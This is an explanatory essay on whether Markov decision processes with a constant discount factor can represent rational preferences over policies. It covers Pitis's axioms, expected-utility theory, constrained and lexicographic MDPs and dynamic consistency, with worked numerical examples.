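# Can a Constant Discount Factor Represent Every Rational Preference over Policies?

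## What does it mean for a decision process to represent preferences over policies?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world where chance plays a part. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, with each further step multiplying their value by the same number, the discount factor. The MDP is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act by trial and error. Economists and operations researchers also use it.

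Designers use rewards and a discount factor to represent their judgements about which ways of behaving are better, and they seldom care about the rewards themselves. Whether every coherent ranking of ways of behaving can be represented like this depends on what exactly the ranking compares and how much of it the rewards and discount factor must reproduce.

### States, policies and value

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a process without rewards. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action, and a distribution over initial states. The process runs forever, so a task that ends enters a terminal state that repeats endlessly. Adding a bounded reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ in [0, 1) turns this process into a Markov decision process (MDP).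 The transitions describe the world, while the designer can express a preference through the reward and the discount factor. The reward is "Markov", which means that it depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy attaches one action to each state, or one set of probabilities over actions, and applies it whenever that state recurs. A history-dependent policy may also take account of everything that has happened so far, including how many steps have passed. The value of a policy Π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

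V(s, Π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running a working machine earns 10 but breaks it one time in ten. Servicing it earns 6 and always keeps it working. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, servicing forever has the value 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Let x be the value of running forever. A run earns 10 now and leaves the machine working with probability 0.9, so x = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × x. This gives x = 10/0.19, or about 52.6, so servicing forever is better than running forever.

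With γ = 0.5, the same sums give 12 for servicing and about 18.2 for running, so running is better. The ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.87. The machine and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the reversal is due only to the discount factor.

### Why discount at all

Two of the usual reasons for discounting are mathematical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bounded rewards and a γ below 1 keep an endless sum of discounted rewards finite and make the standard methods converge. These methods start with a guess at the value of every state and improve it round by round. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain why this works. If two calculations start from different guesses, each round shrinks the largest gap between their values for any state to at most γ times its former size,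 so both converge to the same answer.

Discounting can also reflect facts about the world. If every step carries a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to that point equals the discounted value. At γ = 0.9, the chance of stopping is one in ten at each step. People may also simply prefer to have things sooner, and economists read (1 − γ)/γ as an interest rate, which is about 11 per cent per step when γ = 0.9.

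Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that describes the environment from "artificial" discounting, which the analyst imposes to make the method work. They also caution that a constant γ may misdescribe the random stop when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. Finite sums do not require a constant γ either. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* drops the discount factor and instead requires that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1, so any preference about timing must be expressed in the rewards.

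These reasons are either matters of convenience or hold only in particular circumstances. None of them shows that a rational person's preferences must take this form. Pitis addressed this gap. Constant discounting had worked for tasks with clear objectives, such as games, but nobody had established that it suits general use, for instance as a model of what people want.

### What the preferences are about

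We need to say what a person is comparing before we can ask whether numbers can reproduce their preference. Pitis wants strict preference to be asymmetric, meaning that nobody may prefer p to q and also q to p. Without further assumptions, two natural candidates for what is being compared fail this test.

One candidate is the trajectory, the full record of states and actions. Consider a trajectory in which the machine ran for twenty steps and never broke, which happens about one time in eight. It is better than twenty steps of servicing if we judge it by what happened, but it was a series of lucky gambles if we judge it by what could have happened. The trajectory alone does not determine which judgement is right. It also does not show how the agent would have behaved in a difficult region that it risked entering but avoided, so we have to assume that behaviour to assess the risk.

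The other candidate is the policy by itself, but which of two policies is better can depend on the starting state. "Always keep left" is better than "always keep right" for a car that starts in Britain and worse for a car that starts in France. If neither car can ever reach the other country, no single ranking of the two policies is correct for both.

Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects. A prospect is a pair (s, Π), where s is a starting state and Π is the policy that the agent follows from there. It represents the resulting random process before any chance event has been resolved. Including the starting state avoids the problem with bare policies, and leaving the chance events unresolved avoids the problem with trajectories.

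Preferences also have to cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over finitely many prospects, such as a fair coin toss between "working machine, service forever" and "working machine, run forever". Lotteries let us measure how strongly someone prefers one prospect to another, which we cannot do from a ranking of the prospects alone.

This choice of object makes some preferences hard to observe, as Pitis concedes. An agent in the middle of a process only ever chooses between prospects that start from its current state, so it never reveals whether it would rather be in another state with another policy. Pitis defends such preferences with a device from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, a choice from behind a "veil of ignorance", where the chooser does not yet know which position will be theirs. He argues that the designer of an agent is partly in that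 situation, since the designer can set the agent's internal state and may be unsure which history that state corresponds to. This argument makes the comparisons meaningful as a standard of rationality, but it does not provide a way to elicit them.

### Preferences that ignore the past

A prospect specifies the present state but not how the agent reached it. If the past could reverse a preference, the agent could prefer one prospect to another on Monday and have the opposite preference on Tuesday, which would again violate asymmetry. Pitis rules this out by assuming that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier history, an assumption he calls Markov preference.

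Taken literally, this assumption looks too strong. For example, a robot may have to bring one cup of coffee to an office. When it is in the corridor, whether it should go to the kitchen or back to its charger depends on whether it has already delivered the cup, and its position does not show that. Pitis defends the assumption by arguing that one may consider only choices at the start, when there is no history, and that some preference structures, including the usual criteria for MDPs, imply it anyway. Pitis also argues that many agents have no access to the past, so for them the assumption is a design constraint.

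In his most general defence, he constructs new states from historical prospects, each of which pairs a complete history with the policy that the agent will follow from the history's last state. He sorts the histories into classes, and each class becomes a new state. Two histories belong to the same class if they end in the same state and the person ranks every pair of policies the same way after both. The robot's corridor splits into "corridor, coffee delivered" and "corridor, coffee not delivered", and within each of these new states, the rest of the history doesn't affect how the person ranks policies.

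A designer can write memory into the states in this way, so the assumption is less restrictive than it first seems. However, Pitis points out that the new set of states may be uncountably infinite even when the original set is finite.

### Other choices of object

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over probability distributions of finite histories instead of prospects. A distribution, unlike a single history, includes the bad outcomes that could have happened. In a given environment, every policy produces such a distribution for each length n, and the paper counts one policy as at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good at every length beyond some point. Two policies that produce identical distributions must therefore rank equally, even if they would act differently in a state that neither ever reaches.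 Pitis gets the same result for prospects from a separate axiom.

A framework must also settle how to treat policies that randomise. In the 2019 framework, such a policy amounts to a lottery over prospects. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) narrows the domain to "base prospects", whose policies are deterministic, so that all the randomness inside them comes from the environment. Pitis does this because an agent that picks at random could still have picked otherwise, and that freedom may be worth more than an outside lottery with the same odds. The narrower domain leaves the value of this freedom open, whereas the 2019 axioms set it at zero. The 2019 treatment is still the relevant one for constant discounting, because a standard MDP also values a randomised choice at the probability-weighted average of its options.

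### Three senses of "represent"

Every prospect now has a utility U, which stands for the true preferences, and a value V, which comes from the MDP. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning treats the reward as known and given from outside, while economists try to recover utility from people's choices. An MDP represents the preferences to the extent that V agrees with U, and there are three levels of agreement.

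A decision process represents a person's preferences in the weakest sense if the policy with the highest value is the one the person likes best. A stronger sense requires V to rank all policies from a given state as the person does. The strongest requires V to rank all lotteries over prospects as the person does, when each lottery is valued at the average of its prospects' values. This holds exactly when V is a positive affine transformation of U, meaning U multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

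The machine example shows how these can differ. The table gives the values of four policies for a working machine at γ = 0.9, next to the utilities of three imaginary owners.

| Policy from "working" | Value V | Ana's U | Ben's U | Cleo's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service forever | 60.0 | 60 | 60 | 6.00 |
| Run once, then service forever | 58.6 | 51 | 54 | 5.86 |
| Service once, then run forever | 53.4 | 55 | 53 | 5.34 |
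| Run forever | 52.6 | 50 | 50 | 5.26 |

Servicing forever is the best policy for all three owners and has the highest value in the MDP. Ana's order differs from the MDP's in the second and third rows, so for her only the best policy matches. Ben's order is the same as the MDP's, but he prefers a fair coin toss between the top and bottom rows, with expected utility 55, to running once and then servicing, with utility 54. In the MDP, the toss has an expected value of 56.3, which is lower than the 58.6 for running once and then servicing. Cleo's utilities are a tenth of the MDP's values, so her preferences match the MDP's for every lottery over these prospects.

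Ben's case depends on ranking only deterministic policies. If policies can randomise and remember past actions, the coin toss he likes is also a policy, because the first action reveals how the coin fell. An ordering of all randomised policies from one state therefore determines the preferences over lotteries from that state, so the strongest sense adds only comparisons between different starting states.

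How closely a decision process should match preferences over policies depends on its use. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, object to describing a task by its best policy alone. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly, but naming that policy does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands still at the start. They consider richer descriptions: a set of acceptable policies, an order of policies, and an order of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. One such task is "always move in the same direction", where the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward places exactly these four above all others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in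 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise judges ways of stating an objective by the policy orders they can produce, and describes an order that Markov rewards cannot produce.

These results don't answer the question about rational preference. Abel and colleagues allow any set or ordering of policies as a task, even an incoherent one, so a failure to represent a task may be due to its incoherence rather than to the discounted sum. Pitis instead imposes rationality conditions first and then asks which preferences an MDP can reproduce.

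Whether a constant discount is enough depends on which of the three senses is meant. If preferences satisfy his axioms and a best policy exists, an MDP with a constant discount can always match that best policy. It cannot always match the order of the other policies or the preferences over lotteries, as his example of a walker on three paths along a cliff shows. Matching those in every case requires a discount that can vary with the state and the action.

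## What do asymmetry, transitivity, independence and continuity require?

Pitis derives his form of utility from seven axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Pitis applies them to lotteries over prospects. He calls asymmetry natural once preferences ignore the past, but he declines to argue for the other three, which theorists have debated for decades. Much of that debate is relevant to rewards, because each axiom excludes some goals a designer might want an agent to have.

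### The four axioms

The notation p ≻ q means that a person strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r is a lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. A single prospect counts as a lottery with one possible result. The axioms hold for all lotteries p, q and r.

Asymmetry is the condition that led Pitis to compare prospects:

if p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p.

An owner who prefers servicing a working machine forever to running it forever cannot also prefer running it forever.

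Negative transitivity concerns the absence of preference:

if not p ≻ q, and not q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r.

Equivalently, the axiom requires that if p is better than r, any other lottery q is worse than p, better than r, or both. Suppose someone prefers a week's holiday to a day's holiday. For any other option, such as a new coat, they must prefer the week to the coat, the coat to the day, or both.

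With asymmetry, this gives ordinary transitivity, meaning that if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then p ≻ r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual defence of transitivity, the "money pump". Suppose someone finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. They will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, which leaves them with what they started with but less money.

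Independence concerns mixtures that share a component:

if p ≻ q and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana, while both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

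Continuity rules out infinite differences in worth:

if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Suppose someone ranks apple above banana above chocolate. Continuity requires that they prefer a gamble that almost certainly gives the apple, and otherwise the chocolate, to a sure banana. This means no result can be so bad that even the slightest chance of it makes a gamble worse than the sure option. They must also prefer the sure banana if the gamble almost certainly gives the chocolate.

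### Incomparable prospects

Many papers state the axioms with weak preference, "at least as good as", and require completeness, which means that of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. Pitis does not list completeness, but his axioms imply it. Gray's *The Basic Rationality Postulates* defines "x is at least as good as y" as "y is not better than x", and calls x and y equally valuable when neither is better. Asymmetry means that two lotteries cannot each be better than the other, so at least one is at least as good as the other. Negative transitivity then makes weak preference transitive.

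These definitions treat every absence of preference as indifference, but a person may also have no preference between two options because they cannot compare them. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

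Let p be the legal career, p⁺ the same career with a slightly higher salary, and q the musical career. The person prefers neither p⁺ to q nor q to p. By negative transitivity, they do not prefer p⁺ to p. But surely they prefer the same job with more pay. The axioms therefore rule out a q that is incomparable with both p and an improved p.

Philosophers have answered this "small-improvement argument" in several ways. One answer is that the person may not know which career is better. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang accepts the argument and concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". The careers are then comparable, but the axioms are not saved, because if p and q are on a par,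 neither is better, and the derivation above still holds.

The dispute matters for reward design because a reward function assigns numbers, any two of which can be compared. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that anyone who writes a goal as a reward must reject the idea that some values are incomparable. Some people think that happiness and justice are incomparable, and it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Abel and his colleagues don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using them.

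An agent never has to choose between prospects that start from different states, so defining a preference as just a disposition to choose gives only weak support for completeness over prospects. Some economists would use that definition to argue that completeness holds automatically, since a person who faces a choice must do something.

A better reply, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows gaps in a person's preferences, provided that the person could fill them without breaking the other requirements. Most decision theorists follow him in this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory. Raz's chooser meets this condition, since they could coherently rank p⁺ above p and p above q, or put q first. A designer with such gaps can still write down a reward, but it will represent only one of several ways to fill them. The reward will therefore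 partly express a decision by the designer rather than a preference they already had.

### From break-even odds to a number

The expected-utility theorem connects the four axioms to numbers. A person's preferences over lotteries of prospects satisfy them if and only if there is a function U that assigns a number to every prospect, such that for all lotteries p and q:

p ≻ q exactly when Σ p(z)U(z) > Σ q(z)U(z).

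Here p(z) is the probability of prospect z under lottery p, so each sum is an expected utility. By the same theorem, another function represents the same preferences if and only if it is a positive affine transformation of U.

We can find an outcome's utility from the odds at which a person is indifferent between a lottery and getting that outcome for sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, we can vary the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between the two until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

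Independence and continuity ensure that some chance of Cardiff makes the traveller indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. Independence means that a higher chance of Cardiff always makes the lottery better, so there is a single threshold at which the lottery stops being worse than Bangkok. If the lottery at that threshold were strictly better than Bangkok, continuity would keep it better after mixing in a little more Amsterdam, so the threshold would have to be lower. The same reasoning shows that the lottery at the threshold cannot be strictly worse, so the traveller must be indifferent.

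We assign utilities to prospects outside the original range in a similar way. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Cardiff and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Delhi and a 3/4 chance of Amsterdam, then a quarter of Delhi's utility equals 1, so Delhi has utility 4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are 4U + 1, and they give the same ranking of every lottery. Saying that one prospect has twice the utility of another is therefore meaningless, because shifting the zero point changes the ratio. But the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on both scales, so that comparison is meaningful.

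### What the axioms leave open about time

The theorem shows that preferences that satisfy the axioms yield a utility function and, conversely, that any assignment of numbers to prospects yields preferences that satisfy the axioms. The axioms don't refer to steps, delays or continuations. They treat a prospect as an indivisible prize, like a trip to Cardiff, even though it is a process that unfolds over time.

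In Pitis's cliff example, a walker can follow a low, middle or high path forever, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. These utilities imply that the walker is indifferent between the high path and a fair coin toss between the low and middle paths. This preference is unusual, but the four axioms allow it, as they would allow any other utilities for the three paths.

The four axioms leave a lot of freedom. Suppose the owner of the machine from the previous section assigns 60 to servicing it forever, 50 to running it forever, and 70 to servicing it once and then running it forever. The preferences these numbers represent satisfy all four axioms. But servicing keeps the machine working, so after one service the owner faces the same situation as before. They then prefer servicing it forever to running it forever, although their favourite plan was to start running it at that point.

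No MDP with these states can reproduce the owner's order. In an MDP, "service once, then run forever" and "service forever" begin with the same reward for servicing, so their values differ only by γ times the difference between running forever and servicing forever. If servicing forever is better than running forever, adding one service before both cannot reverse the order, whatever the value of γ. The four axioms therefore do not imply a discount factor, whether constant or variable. Ruling out preferences like the owner's requires another axiom, dynamic consistency, which links preferences before an action to preferences after it.

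Bowling and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from preferences over histories. Given the four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus a constant, the utility of the empty history. But the reward may not be Markov, because computing it may require a complete memory of the past. Suppose a robot's history has a utility of 10 if it delivered exactly one cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. Its first delivery earns +10 and its second earns −10, even if the robot does the same thing both times.

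### A cap on expected cost

Designers often want an agent to do well on one measure while keeping another within a limit. A constrained MDP expresses such a goal by having the agent maximise the expected sum of one reward, subject to thresholds on the expected sums of other rewards. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that must limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic activity.

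Goals that cap expected cost can violate independence. Suppose the aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below 1, and any option within the cap is better than any option over it.

| Option | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 2 | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 5 | 1 | Yes |

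A is better than B because B exceeds the cap. When each is mixed half and half with C, both mixtures are within the cap, and the one with B is better because it has the higher reward. This reversal violates independence, which requires the order to stay the same. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of this kind in a small environment with two actions.

The preferences among the same three options also violate continuity. A is better than C, and C is better than B, but replacing even a tiny part of A with B raises the expected cost above 1, so every mixture of A and B is worse than C.

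In Szepesvári's example of how this affects behaviour, a process starts in a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 of the main reward and −1 of the secondary reward. An agent that starts in the right state earns +1 of both. The expected secondary reward must be at least 0.

If the process always starts on the left, the agent must always stay there. If it starts on the left with probability 3/4, the best policy is to stay with probability 2/3 and move with probability 1/3, which brings the expected secondary reward to 0. If it starts on the left with probability 1/2 or less, the agent should always move. The best policy in the left state therefore depends on how likely the process was to start somewhere else. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that never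 randomises is best from every starting state.

The constraint can be made part of a single reward by adding the secondary reward, multiplied by a weight λ, but no weight makes the 2/3 policy the unique best one. Moving right then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every policy is equally good, including policies that break the constraint.

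Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained MDPs do not always express goals in their sense, because they define goals through preferences that must satisfy the axioms. This reply settles the matter only for someone who already accepts independence. A more persuasive argument concerns what happens after the coin toss. Someone who holds the mixture of B and C plans to take B if the coin lands heads. Once it does, B has an expected cost of 2, so they want A instead and abandon their plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

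In some settings, though, changing the plan would be a mistake. Suppose a company operates a thousand robots with an average budget of 1 each, and every robot tosses its own coin. About five hundred take B, and the total cost is close to 1,000, which is within budget. If each of those robots switched to A after seeing heads, the company would lose half its reward and leave half its budget unspent. The budget applies to the whole fleet, so judging each robot's choice separately misrepresents the company's aim.

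Some apparent violations of the axioms disappear when outcomes are described more fully. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses utilities that depend partly on what would have happened under a different choice. Critics had claimed that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The paper proves that the preferences satisfy the axioms if each outcome includes what would have happened under the other choices, but can violate them if outcomes include only what did happen.

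A similar move would replace the cap with a different goal. We could assign a very low utility to every prospect whose expected cost exceeds the cap and average these utilities in the usual way. This would satisfy independence, but a coin toss between B and C would count as half a breach, even though its expected cost is within the cap.

Independence also excludes some risk-sensitive goals. It conflicts, too, with the "entropy bonus" that many reinforcement learning algorithms add to reward the agent for spreading its choices over several actions. Suppose two actions are each worth 10 and the agent picks between them with equal probability. By independence, the choice is worth 10. With a bonus of standard strength, it is worth 10 plus the natural logarithm of 2, or about 10.69. The 2026 paper by Pitis removes this conflict by using a narrower domain of base prospects, and the bonus then measures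 the value of being free to choose.

### An aim with absolute priority

Continuity fails when one aim takes absolute priority over another. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a condition they call "Safety First". It assumes one unsafe outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Let p and q be safe lotteries with p better than q. A lottery that gives p with probability 0.999999 and otherwise the unsafe outcome is still worse than q, and the same is true for any other probability below 1.

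A large penalty cannot reproduce such a preference. Suppose p is worth 10, q is worth 0 and the unsafe outcome is worth minus one million. An agent that maximises expected utility will give up q for a chance at p whenever the risk of the unsafe outcome is below about one in 100,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence still have an expected utility function without continuity, but each utility may be a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. Vectors are compared in lexicographic order, the way words are ordered in a dictionary, so each entry matters only if all earlier entries are equal.

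Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to decisions over time. They consider lotteries over finite sequences of events and add an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, putting the same event in front of two lotteries either leaves the preference between them unchanged or, if the event is terminal, makes the person indifferent between all continuations. They prove that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness if and only if they have a lexicographic utility u, equal to zero for the empty sequence, with

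u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is an event and τ is the sequence that comes after it. The reward r(e) is a vector, and the multiplier Γ(e) is a matrix. For a terminal event the matrix is zero. Otherwise it has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, so a lower-priority aim in the future can never affect a higher-priority one. They call the resulting model a lexicographic MDP.

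In the theorem, continuity determines whether a single number is enough to represent the preferences. Memorylessness, an axiom about time, produces the step-by-step form, but the multiplier can still vary from event to event. To obtain the same constant γ at every step, Shakerinava and colleagues replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

Under Safety First, the utility needs only two entries. The first is the probability of staying safe minus 1, and the second is the probability of staying safe times the expected utility of the safe outcomes. A lottery that is safe with probability 0.999 and then worth 1,000 has the utility (−0.001, 999). One that is safe with probability 0.9991 and then worth 1 has the utility (−0.0009, 0.9991), and it is better because its first entry is higher. The multiplier on the safety entry is always 1, so a disaster in a hundred steps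 counts as much as one now, even if the agent discounts everything else.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state and neither randomises nor uses memory, provided there are finitely many states and actions and every diagonal entry of the multipliers is below 1. The proof keeps only the actions that are best for the first entry, then repeats the process with the remaining actions for the next entry. Constrained MDPs lack this property, according to Shakerinava and colleagues, because they violate independence, which lexicographic MDPs satisfy. The theorem as stated does not cover the Safety First model from the same paper, which has a diagonal entry of exactly 1.

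Absolute priority is a demanding assumption, because an agent with such preferences would give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk. If every available action carries a slightly different risk, the agent will ignore reward entirely. Most people accept some risk for a small benefit, as when they drive to a shop for something they could do without. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals which cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single-number reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. If only finitely many policies are in contention, there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, so a large enough penalty for disaster will select the same best policy as absolute priority. It will still misrank some lotteries, because a lottery's chance of disaster can be arbitrarily small.

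## What does dynamic consistency add, and what form of utility follows?

The four expected-utility axioms do not rule out the machine owner's inconsistent plans, because they do not relate one prospect to another. Pitis adds two axioms that relate prospects across a single step. He argues that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, an observer could infer little about an agent's future behaviour from its past, and learning would be impossible.

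### Actions that can never be taken

Under Pitis's fifth axiom, if two policies generate the same random process from a starting state, the person is indifferent between them from that state. Parts of a policy that never come into play therefore don't affect the ranking. For example, a serviced machine never breaks, so "service forever, and scrap the machine if it breaks" and "service forever, and keep the machine if it breaks" produce the same process from "working" and must rank equally there.

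This is a weak condition. If a serviced machine broke even one time in a million, the two processes would differ and the owner could prefer one of them. The condition also allows the owner to care a great deal about what happens to broken machines, since the two policies can still differ in value from the state "broken". The axiom does exclude one kind of task that Abel and colleagues used against Markov rewards. In that kind of task, as Bowling and colleagues describe it, the designer accepts only one action in a state that the agent never reaches.

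This axiom lets Pitis write aΠ for "take action a now, then follow Π" without saying what the agent would have done now in some other state. Four years later, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) did not need a separate axiom, because it defined a prospect as the random process itself, so two policies that generate the same process are the same prospect.

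### Plans before and after an action

The sixth axiom, dynamic consistency, rules out the owner's plans. Let T(s, a) be the lottery over next states that follows from taking action a in state s. For all policies Π and Ω:

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).

The left side compares two plans before the action, and the right side compares them just after it. So an owner who ranks servicing forever above running forever must rank them the same way as plans for after the first service.

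The 2023 paper gives an example of how inconsistency causes trouble. Each day an agent either works or plays. Play earns 0.5, discounted by a factor of 0.5 per day, and work earns 0.3, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day. The total discounted reward is 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, 3.18 for playing twice and then working, and 1.00 for playing forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, because it prefers this to playing for two days (3.20 against 3.18). But tomorrow it faces the same choice and prefers to play for one more day before working (3.20 against 3.00). This repeats every day, so the agent plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

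Dynamic consistency looks less attractive when preferences change over time. Pitis points out that it makes the preferences held at the first step decisive for every later step, and he doubts that a generation should have to carry out the wishes of its ancestors. One compromise he proposes is to let each decision-maker commit to only a limited number of steps. An agent that plays once and then works for thirty days has collected about 3.09, more than working forever would bring, so it loses little by letting its later selves decide what to do after that. The objection is weaker in the 2019 framework, where the assumption of Markov preference keeps preferences the same at all times.

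The axiom requires preferences to agree before and after an action, but not before and after chance is resolved. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability. A picnic is worth 20 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and a museum visit is worth 8 in either. Before anyone knows the weather, the picnic is the better plan, by 10 to 8. If it rains, the museum is better. This change of preference is coherent, and the person can do better with the plan "picnic if it's sunny, museum if it rains", which is worth 14.

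Independence covers choices made once chance is resolved. If two plans differ only in what to do in the rain, they are mixtures that share the same plan for sunny weather, so independence requires the person to rank them in advance exactly as they would in the rain. Someone with a cap on expected cost who abandons a plan once the outcome is known therefore violates independence rather than dynamic consistency. Neither condition makes the other redundant. Chew and Epstein (1989) cite a result by Johnsen and Donaldson that consistency over time does not by itself imply expected utility.

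Some conclusions about optimal policies require only a preference order, without numerical rewards. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975), one of the works on which Pitis based his axioms, shows that in infinite-horizon decision problems with such an order, an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal.

Pitis proves a similar result as follows. Let Π be a best policy from every state. After one step, restarting Π is at least as good as continuing it. By dynamic consistency, taking Π's first step and then restarting Π is at least as good as following Π throughout. Repeating the argument shows that applying Π's first-step rule for any finite number of steps and then restarting Π is also at least as good. Horizon continuity, Pitis's seventh axiom, extends the conclusion to the policy that applies the rule forever. The argument uses neither rewards nor a discount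 factor.

### Deriving the reward and the multiplier

For a fixed state s and action a, each policy Π that could follow has a utility before the action, U(s, aΠ), and a utility after it, E[U(s′, Π)], which averages over the states s′ that the action may lead to. Dynamic consistency means that both utilities rank these policies in the same order, but this still allows the utility before the action to be any increasing function of the utility after it.

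Pitis narrows this down with randomised policies. A policy can toss a coin and then follow Π or Ω, and he treats such a policy as a lottery over the two. The continuations therefore include lotteries over continuations, and both utilities value a lottery at the average of its parts. Both are then expected-utility functions for the same preferences. By the expected-utility theorem, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. If we call the constant R(s, a) and the positive factor Γ(s, a), we get his Theorem 3:

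U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)].

Suppose a traveller can reach a city by ferry or train, and then has a dull, modest or splendid stay.

| Stay | Utility on arrival | Utility before leaving by ferry | Utility before leaving by train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Modest | 4 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Splendid | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The top and bottom rows determine the middle one. On arrival, the modest stay is as good as a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the splendid stay and a 60 per cent chance of the dull one. The traveller must also be indifferent between the two before leaving. The modest stay is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 by ferry and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 by train. For each mode of travel, the values of all stays before leaving lie on a straight line when plotted against their values on arrival. The ferry's line starts at 3 and has a slope of (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5,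 so R = 3 and Γ = 0.5. For the train, R = 1 and Γ = 0.9.

No axiom relates the two slopes. Dynamic consistency applies to each journey separately and requires only that the journey preserve the traveller's ranking of the stays. The ferry may shrink the differences in value between stays more than the train does, perhaps because it takes longer. The traveller prefers the ferry if the stay is worth less than 5 on arrival and the train if it is worth more.

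Applying the formula again at every step gives a sum like the one in an ordinary MDP, except that the weight on each reward is the product of the multipliers before it:

R(s₀, a₀) + Γ(s₀, a₀)R(s₁, a₁) + Γ(s₀, a₀)Γ(s₁, a₁)R(s₂, a₂) + …

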